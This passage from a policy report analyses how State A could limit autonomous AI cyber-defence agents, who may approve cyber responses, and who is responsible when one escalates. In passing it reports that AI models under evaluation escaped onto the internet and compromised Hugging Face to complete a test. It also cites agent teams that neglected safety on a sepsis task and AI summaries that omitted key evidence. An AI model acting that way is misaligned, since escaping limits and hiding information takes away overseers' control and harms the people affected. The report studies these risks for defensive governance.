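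A simple model shows when two defences reacting to each other would escalate. Let *a* be the number of hostile-looking actions that State A's agent takes for each one it detects, and *b* the same number for State B's agent. Each full round multiplies the activity by *a* × *b*, so activity grows if *a* × *b* is greater than 1. If both numbers are 1.2, activity grows by a factor of 1.44 per round and about 38 over ten rounds. At a minute per round, this would take ten minutes, probably less time than State A needs to gather the people who could stop it.

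The activity dies away if *a* × *b* is less than 1, so State A can end the spiral by itself if it keeps *a* low enough. If *b* is 1.2, *a* must be below 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83. An agent that acts only inside State A's network does little that State B could detect, which keeps *a* close to zero. Real agents would not respond at a constant rate, and some responses would be far more serious than others. But the model shows why always responding in proportion is risky between machines. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the exchange never dies away, and a small overestimate on either side makes it grow.

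### How the risk grows with the number of actions

As in the earlier calculation for cyber operations, small risks add up when agents act thousands of times. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing one of State B's thresholds, the chance of at least one crossing in *n* actions is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or 39 per cent for 5,000 actions and 86 per cent for 20,000. An agent that acts every four seconds would take more than 5,000 actions before State A's six-hour deadline. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and many actions inside State A's own network would carry almost no risk of crossing a threshold.

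The formula assumes that the actions are independent, but copies of the same agent share a model, instructions and data. If one copy mistakes a hospital's server for the intruders' server, the others probably will too. The table compares three cases with the same average risk per action.

| How mistakes occur | At least one crossing in 5,000 actions | At least one crossing in 20,000 actions | Average number of crossings in 20,000 actions, if there are any |
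|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 39% | 86% | 2.3 |
| In batches of 20 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 21 |
| Only if the agents have a hidden fault, which is 10% likely and raises the risk to 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 20 |

Shared errors make a completely clean record more likely, but they also mean that when an error does occur, it occurs about 20 times. State B might believe that one disabled server was an accident, but 20 disabled servers would look like a campaign.

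A hidden fault is also easier to find in advance. If it occurs in 1 of every 1,000 actions, a test of 5,000 actions has a 99 per cent chance of revealing it, provided the test reproduces the conditions that trigger it. A peacetime test may not reproduce them. If the agents misread only the kind of traffic that appears in a crisis, the staff could see thousands of clean actions and then several crossings in one morning.

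A governance board would need to see about 30,000 independent actions without a crossing to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk per action is below 1 in 10,000. Retraining changes an agent, so its earlier actions become weaker evidence. The board could loosen the Army's limits on harmless tasks much sooner, but a few months without an incident would do little to prove that an agent is safe to use for dangerous ones.

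### What each limit can and cannot prevent

Limits that exist only as instructions to an agent may fail. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under evaluation had found a way onto the internet and compromised Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, to complete their test. State A should therefore also enforce its limits from outside the agent, for instance with a gateway that blocks connections to foreign military networks whatever the agent requests.

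The most basic limit is a list of permitted targets. State A could let an agent change the navy's supply system and nothing else. This works well at home, where staff know which machines they own, but abroad the list can go out of date within hours, because intruders may abandon a relay and leave an ordinary office router at the same address. Without a list of permitted routes as well, Anderson's question about the water utility remains unanswered.

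State A could let the agent take only reversible actions without approval. However, some effects may remain after an action is reversed. Staff can unlock a clerk's account in seconds, but if the clerk was arranging fuel for a warship, the ship may already have lost its place in the queue. Undoing an action also requires an accurate record of what it changed. In the running example, the intruders control an account that can alter such records, so the agent might restore a false fuel order.

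State A can make an emergency permission expire after a set time, such as two hours. The permission then cannot become permanent unnoticed, and renewing it prompts an officer to consider whether the emergency continues. However, attackers who learn when the permission expires have a reason to wait until then, and busy officers may renew it every two hours without thinking. A block may also stay in place long after the agent has lost the right to impose it, unless State A gives each action its own expiry time.

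A cap on the number of actions limits the risk that builds up over many actions. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per action, a cap of 100 keeps the total risk to about 1 per cent. The cap has to cover all the agents together, because ten agents with 100 actions each bring the risk to almost 10 per cent. It also has to cover the whole crisis. If the count resets daily, the agents can take 5,000 actions in 50 days. Attackers may use up the cap by triggering 100 false alarms before the real attack. A cap also does not limit how severe each action is, and disconnecting one port could do more harm than blocking 100 addresses.

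Finally, State A needs a way to stop its agents. The kill switch in Project Griffin's requirements covers pending actions, so it would not reverse completed ones. An officer also has to notice the problem before using it. If an agent takes ten actions a second and the officer needs a minute to react, the agent will take 600 more actions in that time. A safer design makes the agent stop unless it receives new permission every few minutes, but intruders could then disable the defence by cutting the agent's connection.

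State A can also set a confidence level that the agent must reach before it acts. This works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. As in the earlier example of a sabotage warning, a seemingly reliable system can be wrong about most of the intrusions it flags. Leaders may be tempted to lower the required level in a crisis without knowing how many more mistakes this would cause.

An adversary who discovers the rules behind any of these limits can exploit them. If the agents always isolate a system after a certain pattern of logins, intruders could imitate the pattern and make State A disconnect its own fuel depot. Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, warned industry that adversaries might also attack the agents themselves, leaving the service more exposed than before. State A should keep its exact rules secret, but tests in which its own staff try to make the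 agents disrupt the loading would protect it better.

### When a team of agents leaves safety to someone else

The Army's plan for a team of agents creates another difficulty, because agents that behave well alone can behave worse together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

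In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. No program could do both, so the result showed how the agents weighed safety against cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the percentage of cases caught was 59 points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

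On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An armed force therefore can't assume that a team safe in one job will be safe in another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, discover that it was harming patients, or fix the harm they discovered. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

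Having agents review one another's work did not consistently close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best results came when the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one agent was responsible for meeting it, with the power to change any other agent's work.

The study used only Anthropic's Claude models, and none of its tasks involved defending a network. It still suggests a risk in the Army's approach, because Task Force Lexington gives each agent a narrow role and most of the limits above would narrow those roles further. An agent that may only block addresses could notice that the fuel depot has lost its connection and treat the outage as another agent's problem.

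State A could have one agent manage the combined effects of all the others, but an agent with the power to change everything would be dangerous if it failed. A more cautious version could only pause the others. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this version, so State A would need to try it in exercises. It would also need a named officer to supervise the agent, since software cannot be held accountable for the result.

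### What State A's agents could do that morning

The rules below are one possible way to limit what AI agents may do without approval in the running example. The numbers are illustrative, and State A would have to set and test its own before a crisis.

| Action | May an agent do it alone? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and store network records | Yes | It may not alter the originals |
| Lock a supply account that is altering fuel orders | Yes | The lock ends after 30 minutes unless an officer extends it, and the agents may lock at most five accounts in total |
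| Block an outside address from State A's network | Yes | Each block lasts an hour, with at most 50 in the crisis, and none may affect ports, hospitals or allies |
| Disconnect the whole supply system | No | The duty officer decides, because this could stop the loading |
| Scan computers in another country | No | An officer decides, after considering how the owner would see it |
| Disrupt the intruders' computers | No | Senior approval, and only after the full checking procedure |

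Under these rules, an agent could lock the stolen account within seconds of the first change to a fuel order, even if every officer was busy. No action it could take without approval would damage a system in State B. The agents could still disrupt the navy's work for a morning by locking the wrong five accounts, and someone would have to telephone the depot to resolve the problem.

If State A adopts a scale like the Army's risk continuum, it should apply the scale only to the first three actions. Under heavy attack, the commander might raise the number of blocks allowed from 50 to 500, accepting more disruption at home for a faster defence. For the last two actions, a crisis is a reason to require more human judgement, because State B will then be less inclined to believe that a mistake was unintentional.

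## Deciding who may approve a cyber response

State A's rules require senior approval before anyone disrupts the intruders' computers, but they do not yet specify who gives it or who can object. Under central approval, the head of government or cabinet decides each case after hearing from diplomats, intelligence agencies and lawyers. Under delegation, leaders set conditions in advance and a minister or commander decides each case within them, which is faster but draws on less knowledge.

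### What a wider review adds and costs

Military planners may not know who else is using a target, even when the other user is on their own side. In 2008 the American military dismantled an online forum for extremists that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to spy on its users. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the attack also accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. The CIA had objected beforehand, so consulting other agencies is not enough if nobody has to act on their objections.

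Diplomats are more likely to know how a third country would react. In 2016, before Cyber Command deleted Islamic State propaganda from servers abroad, American officials argued over whether to tell the host governments first. Telling them might have let the plan leak, but not telling them could have angered allies whose police and spies the United States relied on.

A review delays the response. Volt Typhoon used each chain of relays for about four hours, so a review that took a day would approve an attack on computers the group had already left. State A has six hours. Its checking procedure takes a little over two of them, and the foreign ministry and intelligence agency can do their reviews at the same time. If a minister then needs half an hour, about three hours remain. Delegation makes most sense for actions that can't wait more than a few minutes, and State A can take most of those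 inside its own network.

Delegation also requires political judgement, which leaders exercise in advance when they write the conditions. Permission to disable criminals' servers in State B may be sensible in normal times but reckless once the warships are loading. State A could make such permissions lapse when a crisis begins, but this would slow its forces when they may most need to act quickly.

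### How American approval rules changed

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. It required the president's specific approval for any cyberattack that would have "significant consequences", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Cyber War Details Revealed*. These included loss of life, serious damage to property, serious economic or diplomatic harm, and significant retaliation against the United States. Officials therefore had to estimate the risk of escalation before they knew who needed to approve an operation. In an emergency, the military could act in self-defence against an imminent or ongoing attack without waiting for the president.

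Critics thought the interagency reviews delayed operations needlessly, while defenders valued them for considering all the possible repercussions, according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which allows the defence secretary to receive "well-defined authorities" for time-sensitive operations. Lawfare's *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* explains that whoever receives this authority also makes the coordination decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise make. Control over coordination may matter as much as the power to approve, because the same official can then decide how much weight to give a diplomat's objection.

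Congress changed the law in the same month to confirm that secret military cyber operations count as traditional military activities, which are exempt from the rules on covert action. An American agency's operation abroad normally counts as covert action if the agency intends to hide the government's role, and it then requires a written finding by the president and a report to the intelligence committees. The same law authorised "active defense" against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a lawmakers' letter in WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*.

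Under another law, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations, including some with a medium or high estimated probability of political retaliation. But Congress had trouble overseeing the approval policy, NSPM-13, because lawmakers needed more than 17 months to obtain it. MeriTalk reported that after reading the policy, Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was more confident the necessary checks were in place.

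In 2022 the Biden administration set out to restore some of the review. According to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, the revised policy would require the Pentagon to send the White House details of planned operations well in advance and let agencies raise concerns through a "documented dispute resolution process". The State Department would also gain more say over when to warn a third country before American forces entered its networks, PubKGroup reported. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, objected that the military already struggled with the speed of attacks. "No one can seriously believe more speed bumps help," he told WisPolitics. His argument is weaker for an operation prepared over weeks, like the one against Iran in 2019, because other agencies can review it during that time.

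The government has not made public how much of this revision survives. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) write in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that NSPM-13 "and successor policies" replaced PPD-20. Delegation to the military therefore seems to remain the basis of American policy, but outsiders can't tell which operations still need the president's approval. Presidents have stayed involved in the most sensitive decisions. Trump personally approved the 2019 operation against Iran, according to the Washington Post.

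### The Pentagon's delayed cyber strategy

A new Pentagon cyber strategy, the first since 2023, might have clarified how AI fits into these rules. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reported at the start of September 2026 that the strategy would probably appear within days, but its publication was still unconfirmed in early December. Otto's account of Sutton's 22 September speech, given two weeks after the expected date, does not mention a new strategy, which suggests that publication had been delayed.

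Officials had already said the strategy would set out a "clear and specific vision" for AI in the cyber force and give regional commanders more cyber options. Its action plan contains about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort, according to a contractor's job advertisement. None of the contents Defense One described concerned escalation. Sutton also wants the strategy to address the rest of the Pentagon as well as cyber specialists, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. More commanders without a cyber background may therefore ask for these operations.

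The strategy would also have commanders plan cyber operations alongside air strikes and other conventional attacks, which could help reviewers judge the combined effect on an adversary. But if one approval covers the whole plan, a diplomat could easily overlook a single server among a hundred targets, even one that State B also used to warn of nuclear attack.

The White House published its own cyber strategy in March 2026, but according to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, much of the implementation plan is classified. Some of that plan might answer these questions.

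### Private companies and foreign targets

On 12 August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme in which private American companies can break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up the programme. Two directors run it, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Companies propose operations, sometimes using information from other businesses or local governments. The directors must coordinate with each other, review every proposal and give written approval before a company acts.

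The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. This limit is narrower than PPD-20's list of significant consequences, which also included economic harm and retaliation. An operation that destroyed a foreign company's data and provoked a cyberattack in return might have needed the president's approval in 2012, but two department officials could approve it under the new programme if it did not amount to a use of force. The comparison is imperfect because PPD-20 covered operations against foreign governments, while the new programme is meant for criminals. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum leaves open whether anyone else may approve an operation above the limit.

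The programme's procedures must also include checks with the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies so that operations do not interfere with one another. The published text gives none of them an explicit veto, though a classified annex contains further rules. A company that discovers it has exceeded its approved limits must stop and notify the government at once.

A greater escalation risk comes from how the programme defines a criminal group. Officials must assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 hacking groups work entirely for a government, but clear intelligence exists for only 10 of them. Officials would treat the other 90 as criminal, although 20 of those, or 22 per cent, would be working for a government. Weak evidence about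 a state's role could therefore make a group eligible for attack. For a strike abroad, State A would require near certainty about who owned the computers.

Surveillance under the programme could also look like an attack, because the memorandum counts some temporary disruption as surveillance if it is not intended to cause physical effects or affect a system's usability. The law firm Steptoe warns in *Private Sector Hackers* that operations against criminals could intensify the cyber campaigns that hostile governments conduct with those criminals.

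AI could speed up both the proposals and the attacks. The memorandum directs the centre that manages the programme to use automation wherever appropriate, but still requires the directors' written approval. If software helps companies submit 40 proposals a day and each takes 15 minutes to read, a director would need ten hours a day just to read them, and signing could become a formality.

Approving a plan also may not cover everything an AI agent does while carrying it out. If the directors approve disruption of "the group's servers", an agent could choose servers neither director has considered. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that such agents make an operation more likely to exceed its approved limits. Each approval could therefore include the same lists of permitted targets and routes that State A needs for its own agents.

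The programme seems to be at an early stage. In mid-October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the government was still preparing it and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The 2023 text expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, and it does not cover decision support systems or autonomous systems that are not weapons. If State A copied the directive, its version would therefore not cover the software that recommends an attack on the intruders' computers or an agent that carries it out.

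Other rules still apply, including the law of war and the approval rules for the operation itself. Senior officials could not review every script that blocks a suspicious address, which is a practical reason for a separate cyber policy. But it is a poor reason to skip senior review of an agent that can choose targets in another country's military network. State A could require senior review of any agent that can act abroad and use a quicker process for the rest.

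Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. Their proposals include:

- naming one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force
- making operators review every AI-generated target at each stage
- keeping logs and readable records of the system's reasoning
- reviewing the software's legality as a means or method of warfare.

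These changes would leave a gap for State A. Disabling a computer may harm nobody, so it might not count as lethal force. The directive would also still exclude cyber capabilities unless the Pentagon removed that exception.

In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered a newer framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Better assessment could help keep an unreliable model out of service, but it would not establish who may approve the model's recommendations. The human involvement that Bessent described after the US–China talks does not establish this either, because he did not specify how senior the human must be.

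### Approval in Britain and Japan

More governments are building offensive cyber forces and lowering the threshold for using them, according to *Going on the Offensive* (Tan, 2026), an article for an association of technology companies. These governments differ in who takes part in the decision to use these forces.

Britain's National Cyber Force combines staff from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, so intelligence officers can raise conflicts with their own work while an operation is being planned. In 2023 the force published the principles that its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountability includes ministerial oversight and scrutiny from outside the force. Precision concerns the target and timing, and calibration concerns the size and wider effects of an operation. Calibration is closest to restraint, but a force can call an operation calibrated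 and still misjudge how the other side will read it. The principles also do not specify the level of risk at which a minister, rather than an official, must decide.

Japan adopted a more formal check in a 2025 law that lets police and the armed forces enter and disable computers used in serious cyberattacks. They normally need advance approval from an independent commission, but in an emergency they can act first and report afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister if the computers seem to be abroad. The approval requirement gives the commission a real chance to stop an operation, but the emergency exception could weaken this check, particularly if software labels most incidents as urgent.

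State A could involve intelligence staff early, as Britain does, and give someone outside the military the power to refuse, as Japan does. It also has reason to write down who settles disagreements, since the CIA's objection in 2008 did not stop the American attack.

### Who decides what in State A

The following table gives one possible division of authority. A veto prevents an action from starting, while a halt stops one already under way.

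| Step | Recommends | Reviews | May veto | Approves | May halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the AI system's goals and the agents' limits before a crisis | Cyber commander | AI safety officer and legal adviser | Foreign minister | Defence minister | Duty officer can switch the system off |
| Judge who is responsible and why | Network analysts | Intelligence agency | Nobody | Head of military intelligence | Nobody, but new evidence reopens the judgement |
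| Secure the stolen account | Network analysts | Navy supply officer | Nobody | Duty officer | Commander |
| Send State B a private message | Foreign ministry | Intelligence agency | Head of government | Foreign minister | Foreign minister, until it is sent |
| Disrupt the intruders' computers | Commander | Intelligence agency and AI safety officer | Foreign minister, or legal adviser if it is unlawful | Defence minister | Duty officer, commander or either minister |
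| Use armed force | Head of the armed forces | Intelligence agency and foreign ministry | Legal adviser if it is unlawful, and parliament where its consent is required | Head of government | Head of government or defence minister |

The AI system has no role of its own in the table because it only supplies evidence and suggestions to the people who recommend or review an action. The agents may still lock an account under the limits in the previous section, but the duty officer decides whether to keep the lock.

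The commander may not approve the disruption, because the commander is also responsible for getting the ships loaded. The commander might therefore find a risky operation more attractive than someone responsible for relations with State B would. The foreign minister's veto helps offset this bias, though the foreign minister might give too little weight to the danger to the ships. If the two ministers disagree, the head of government decides.

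Nobody can veto the judgement about who is responsible, because a minister should not be able to change the evidence to suit a policy. Analysts who disagree should put their reasons in the report so ministers can read them before choosing a response.

Many more people can halt the disruption than can start it. A duty officer may be the first to notice that the target belongs to a hospital, and should not need a minister's approval to stop the operation. An unnecessary halt could let the intruders escape, but State A can usually try again. Some operations are more dangerous when half finished, so the plan should include a safe stopping point.

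State A also needs a deputy for each minister and a rule for when neither can be reached. If the foreign minister can't be reached, the deputy takes over. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the staff should treat an attack abroad as refused, but the duty officer can still secure State A's own account.

### When a setting changes who decides

A software setting can undo this arrangement without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the system sends a response to the ministers only if its estimated risk of escalation is at least 5 per cent, and otherwise lets the commander approve it. In the earlier calculation, disrupting the intruders' computers had a 10 per cent risk, so the ministers would receive the request. If a software update lowers the estimate to 4.5 per cent, the request goes to the commander instead. The foreign minister loses the veto and may not know that a decision was due.

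Random errors can have the same effect. Suppose an operation's true risk is 6 per cent and the system's estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About 31 per cent of the estimates will fall below the 5 per cent limit, and those requests will bypass the ministers. If staff run the estimate five times and the errors are independent, they have an 84 per cent chance of getting at least one below the limit. A commander in a hurry might use that result without intending to evade the rules.

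In the United States, whether a cyber operation needed presidential approval under PPD-20 depended partly on the expected retaliation. The expected risk of political retaliation still helps determine whether officials must notify Congress of an operation. If they relied on an AI estimate that was too low, they might not notify Congress.

Other settings can transfer authority just as easily:

| Setting | What it can decide unnoticed |
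|---|---|
| The probability at which intruders count as working for State B | Whether the armed forces or the police handle the case |
| The time after which silence counts as consent | Whether the foreign minister keeps a veto |
| The length of time an approval remains valid | Whether a decision from the morning permits an attack that night |
| The size of change that requires a new approval | Whether an agent can add another target |

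Software can therefore influence who makes a decision as well as which options that person sees. An engineer who sets the limit at 5 per cent may only want to send ministers fewer messages, without realising that the setting also removes the foreign ministry from some decisions about attacking another country.

State A can prevent the most serious version of this problem by sending every proposed attack on a foreign network to the ministers, whatever its risk score. For decisions that must depend on an estimate, the staff should use the highest reasonable figure and keep the result of every run. Each request should also show which rule determined its recipient and when that rule last changed. During an exercise, State A could lower a risk estimate and see whether anyone asks why the foreign minister has not received the request.

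## Who is responsible when a response escalates

Even if a request reaches the right ministers, the operation they approve can go wrong. Suppose that by noon State A's staff have secured the stolen account, and an intercepted message has made them almost certain that State B sent the intruders. They still think sabotage is only about as likely as not. The decision support system recommends disabling a server the intruders use to send commands. The server is in State C, which has no part in the dispute, and the system's search has found no other users. The commander recommends the operation, the defence minister approves it and an operator carries it out.

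The server is down for nine hours. It also holds the patient records of a hospital in State C, which has to postpone 30 operations and send ambulances elsewhere, though no patient dies. The intruders had only come to spy, but State B's leaders take the loss of the server as the start of a campaign against their forces. That night their hackers disable the safety controls on the cranes at State A's naval port, and a falling load kills two dockworkers.

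"Responsible" can refer to whoever caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it, deserves blame for it or has to repair it. These may be different people or governments.

### What State A owes State C

Lawyers usually start from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by a United Nations body of legal experts. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution here means a legal link between a state and its own forces or agents, which is different from the staff's judgement about who sent the intruders.

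The operation is easy to attribute to State A. A state is responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their authority, and for contractors who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The articles do not mention software, but State A's forces chose the system and launched the operation. State A therefore can't pass its responsibility to a supplier or an algorithm, and it can't plead that its own approval rules allowed the operation. Academic debate has focused on other questions, and Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, calls the state's responsibility relatively underexplored.

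The obligation State A broke is harder to identify. Many governments hold that disrupting computers on another state's territory without its consent violates that state's sovereignty, but Britain denies that there is a specific rule to this effect for cyber operations. The UN Charter also prohibits the use of force, and lawyers commonly decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical attack. A nine-hour outage without injuries would probably not count as force. State B's operation against the cranes, which killed two people, would be much easier to classify as force.

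State A will say that it never meant to harm a hospital. Lawyers disagree about whether this matters. Many think that a state breaks the prohibition on force only if it intends to use force against another state. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) favours judging a state by the effects of its conduct, what caused them and whether the state could foresee them, partly because opaque software makes intent so hard to establish. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

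International law also recognises circumstances that justify or excuse an otherwise unlawful act. Four of them might seem to help State A.

| Justification or excuse | What State A would have to show | State A's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack or, on some views, an imminent one | The intruders had altered nothing |
| Countermeasure | An earlier unlawful act by the state it acts against | State C had done nothing unlawful |
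| Necessity | The only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, without seriously harming another state's essential interest | The staff had secured the account and could check the fuel orders by hand |
| Force majeure | An unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to comply | It chose to launch the operation and accepted the risk of a mistake |

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful step that an injured state takes to make the responsible state meet its obligations. It must be proportionate and cannot involve force. The injured state should normally call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate first, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. State A did none of this. It also may not have had a case against State B, because international law has no general ban on spying. Even a valid countermeasure against State B would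 not have excused the harm to State C.

If State A broke an obligation to State C, it must make full reparation by restoring the service, paying for the hospital's losses and, if that is not enough, acknowledging the breach or apologising. This may be hard to enforce, because the International Court of Justice can hear the dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction.

State B is legally responsible for the dockworkers' deaths, even though State A's operation came first. Countermeasures can't involve force, so State B could not have justified the deaths as a countermeasure even if State A had wronged it. It is doubtful that State A had, because State B lost only a computer it was using to spy. The law therefore treats the two acts separately, although State A's voters may reasonably blame their own government for starting the exchange.

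### Article 57 and the meaning of "attack"

The most detailed rules on sparing civilians are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They apply in armed conflict, and neither state had fired on the other when State A disabled the server, so they probably did not bind State A that afternoon. If fighting had already begun, the people who planned or decided on an attack would have had to:

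- do everything feasible to verify that the target was a military objective
- choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it
- refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage
- cancel or suspend the attack if it became apparent that they had misjudged either of these points
- warn civilians whom the attack might affect, unless circumstances did not permit it
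- choose the target that endangers civilians least, if several offer a similar advantage.

A search can miss other users of a server, so finding none does not fully verify the target. Suppose 30 per cent of rented servers have more than one customer, and the search misses one in eight of these but never wrongly labels a server as shared. Out of 1,000 servers, it will find no other users on the 700 unshared ones and, on average, on 37.5 of the 300 shared ones. If the search finds no other users, there is still about a 5 per cent chance (37.5 out of 737.5) that someone else depends on the server.

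A commander might accept that risk for one valuable target. But if State A disables 20 servers based on clean results, the chance that at least one is shared rises to 65 per cent. The officials who approve the whole programme can therefore foresee harm to outsiders much more clearly than the commander who considers a single server.

These detailed duties apply only to an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Lawyers take this to mean an act that can be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. A nine-hour outage is an attack if losing the use of a server counts as damage, but not if damage has to be physical.

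In their Lieber Institute article, Pouw and Pijpers show that the rules a state follows can depend on whether it regards a cyber operation as an attack. They imagine two allies that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware disables military systems, and the disruption spreads to civilian ones with severe consequences. One ally regards the operation as an attack and must apply the detailed rules on attacks. The other regards it as an ordinary military operation and does not consider itself bound by those rules, though the civilians suffer the same harm. Pouw and Pijpers warn that states may design operations to stay just under the threshold for an attack, to get the greatest effect with the least accountability.

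The hospital would keep some protection even if the operation fell below the threshold. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally. Medical units have special protection, which the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to international law on cyber operations, extends to data that form an integral part of their work. But a general duty of care gives an officer far less guidance than a duty to verify a target.

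A related dispute is whether data count as an "object" that the targeting rules protect. In the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), Klaudia Klonowska describes a workshop where some experts wanted to protect only essential data. She considers that test impractical, partly because it is hard to say when data stop being essential. Patient records would surely qualify, but State A neither altered nor deleted them. Even a rule that protected all data might not settle whether blocking access counts as damage.

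### What each person knew and could do

It is fairest to judge the people involved by what they knew at the time and what they had the power to change.

| Person | Knew before the server failed | Could have |
|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | A one-page summary, written by the system, which listed no other users | Refused, or asked for more evidence |
| Commander | An analyst's note that the server's owner rents space to several customers | Waited, or recommended something else |
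| Legal adviser | The same summary as the minister | Vetoed the operation if it was unlawful |
| Operator | The approved order and, for the last 40 seconds, a warning of unusual traffic | Halted the operation |
| Developer | Tests in which the search missed one shared server in eight | Improved the search, or shown the uncertainty on screen |

The commander bears the most responsibility. Under State A's own standard, he or she could disrupt the intruders' computers only if sabotage was very likely, and it was not. The account was already secure, so the ships could load while someone followed up on the analyst's note.

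Commanders often have a better excuse than State A's commander, who had several hours to decide. *Standard We Have Yet Chosen*, published on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI target recommendations that he or she cannot fully audit. Australia's March 2026 defence policy on AI sets out principles but does not yet specify what such a commander has to do. Klonowska also accepts that relying on an AI output without further checks may sometimes be reasonable when an operation moves fast.

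State A's commander did not know the error rate because the developer had sent the test results to the office that bought the system, and nobody passed them on. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard of a responsible commander. The missing results excuse State A's commander for not knowing the error rate, but not for disregarding the note.

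A commander can also be at fault for refusing to use AI. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from an American defence studies centre, argues that a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm for the sake of "moral safety". This is persuasive if there is good evidence that the AI would do better. With a less proven system, the commander may not know which choice will cause more harm, and caution is then a reasonable judgement rather than a pursuit of moral safety.

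The defence minister could not inspect the server and had to rely on others, but could still have asked who owned it and how the staff knew that nobody else used it, much as President Trump asked about deaths before the planned strikes on Iran. The system had left the analyst's note out of its summary, and researchers have found similar omissions in summaries by language models. If the minister had allowed such summaries to go forward without a human check, the minister must also answer for that earlier decision.

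The legal adviser approved the operation on the assumption that the intruders were the only users, and should have asked what that assumption was based on. Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but an adviser's conclusion is reliable only if the underlying facts are correct. Because State A gave the adviser a veto, the adviser had some control over the outcome as well as a duty to give sound advice.

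Developers shape decisions long before a crisis. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl argues that people exercise control over a system across its whole life, from the choice to invest in it to the review after its use. In this case the developer chose to display "no other users found" instead of a 5 per cent chance of another user, so people relying on the display couldn't see the uncertainty or question it.

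The developer might still escape liability in court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from some claims over faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. Under a similar rule, State A's developer could point to the test results it sent, and attention would turn to the purchasing office that filed them away.

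Participants in Klonowska's workshop lamented that private companies mostly lack expertise in the law of armed conflict, so teaching engineers that law would help. According to the Lieber Institute account, however, such training must not absolve states or commanders of their own duties.

### Why command responsibility may not apply

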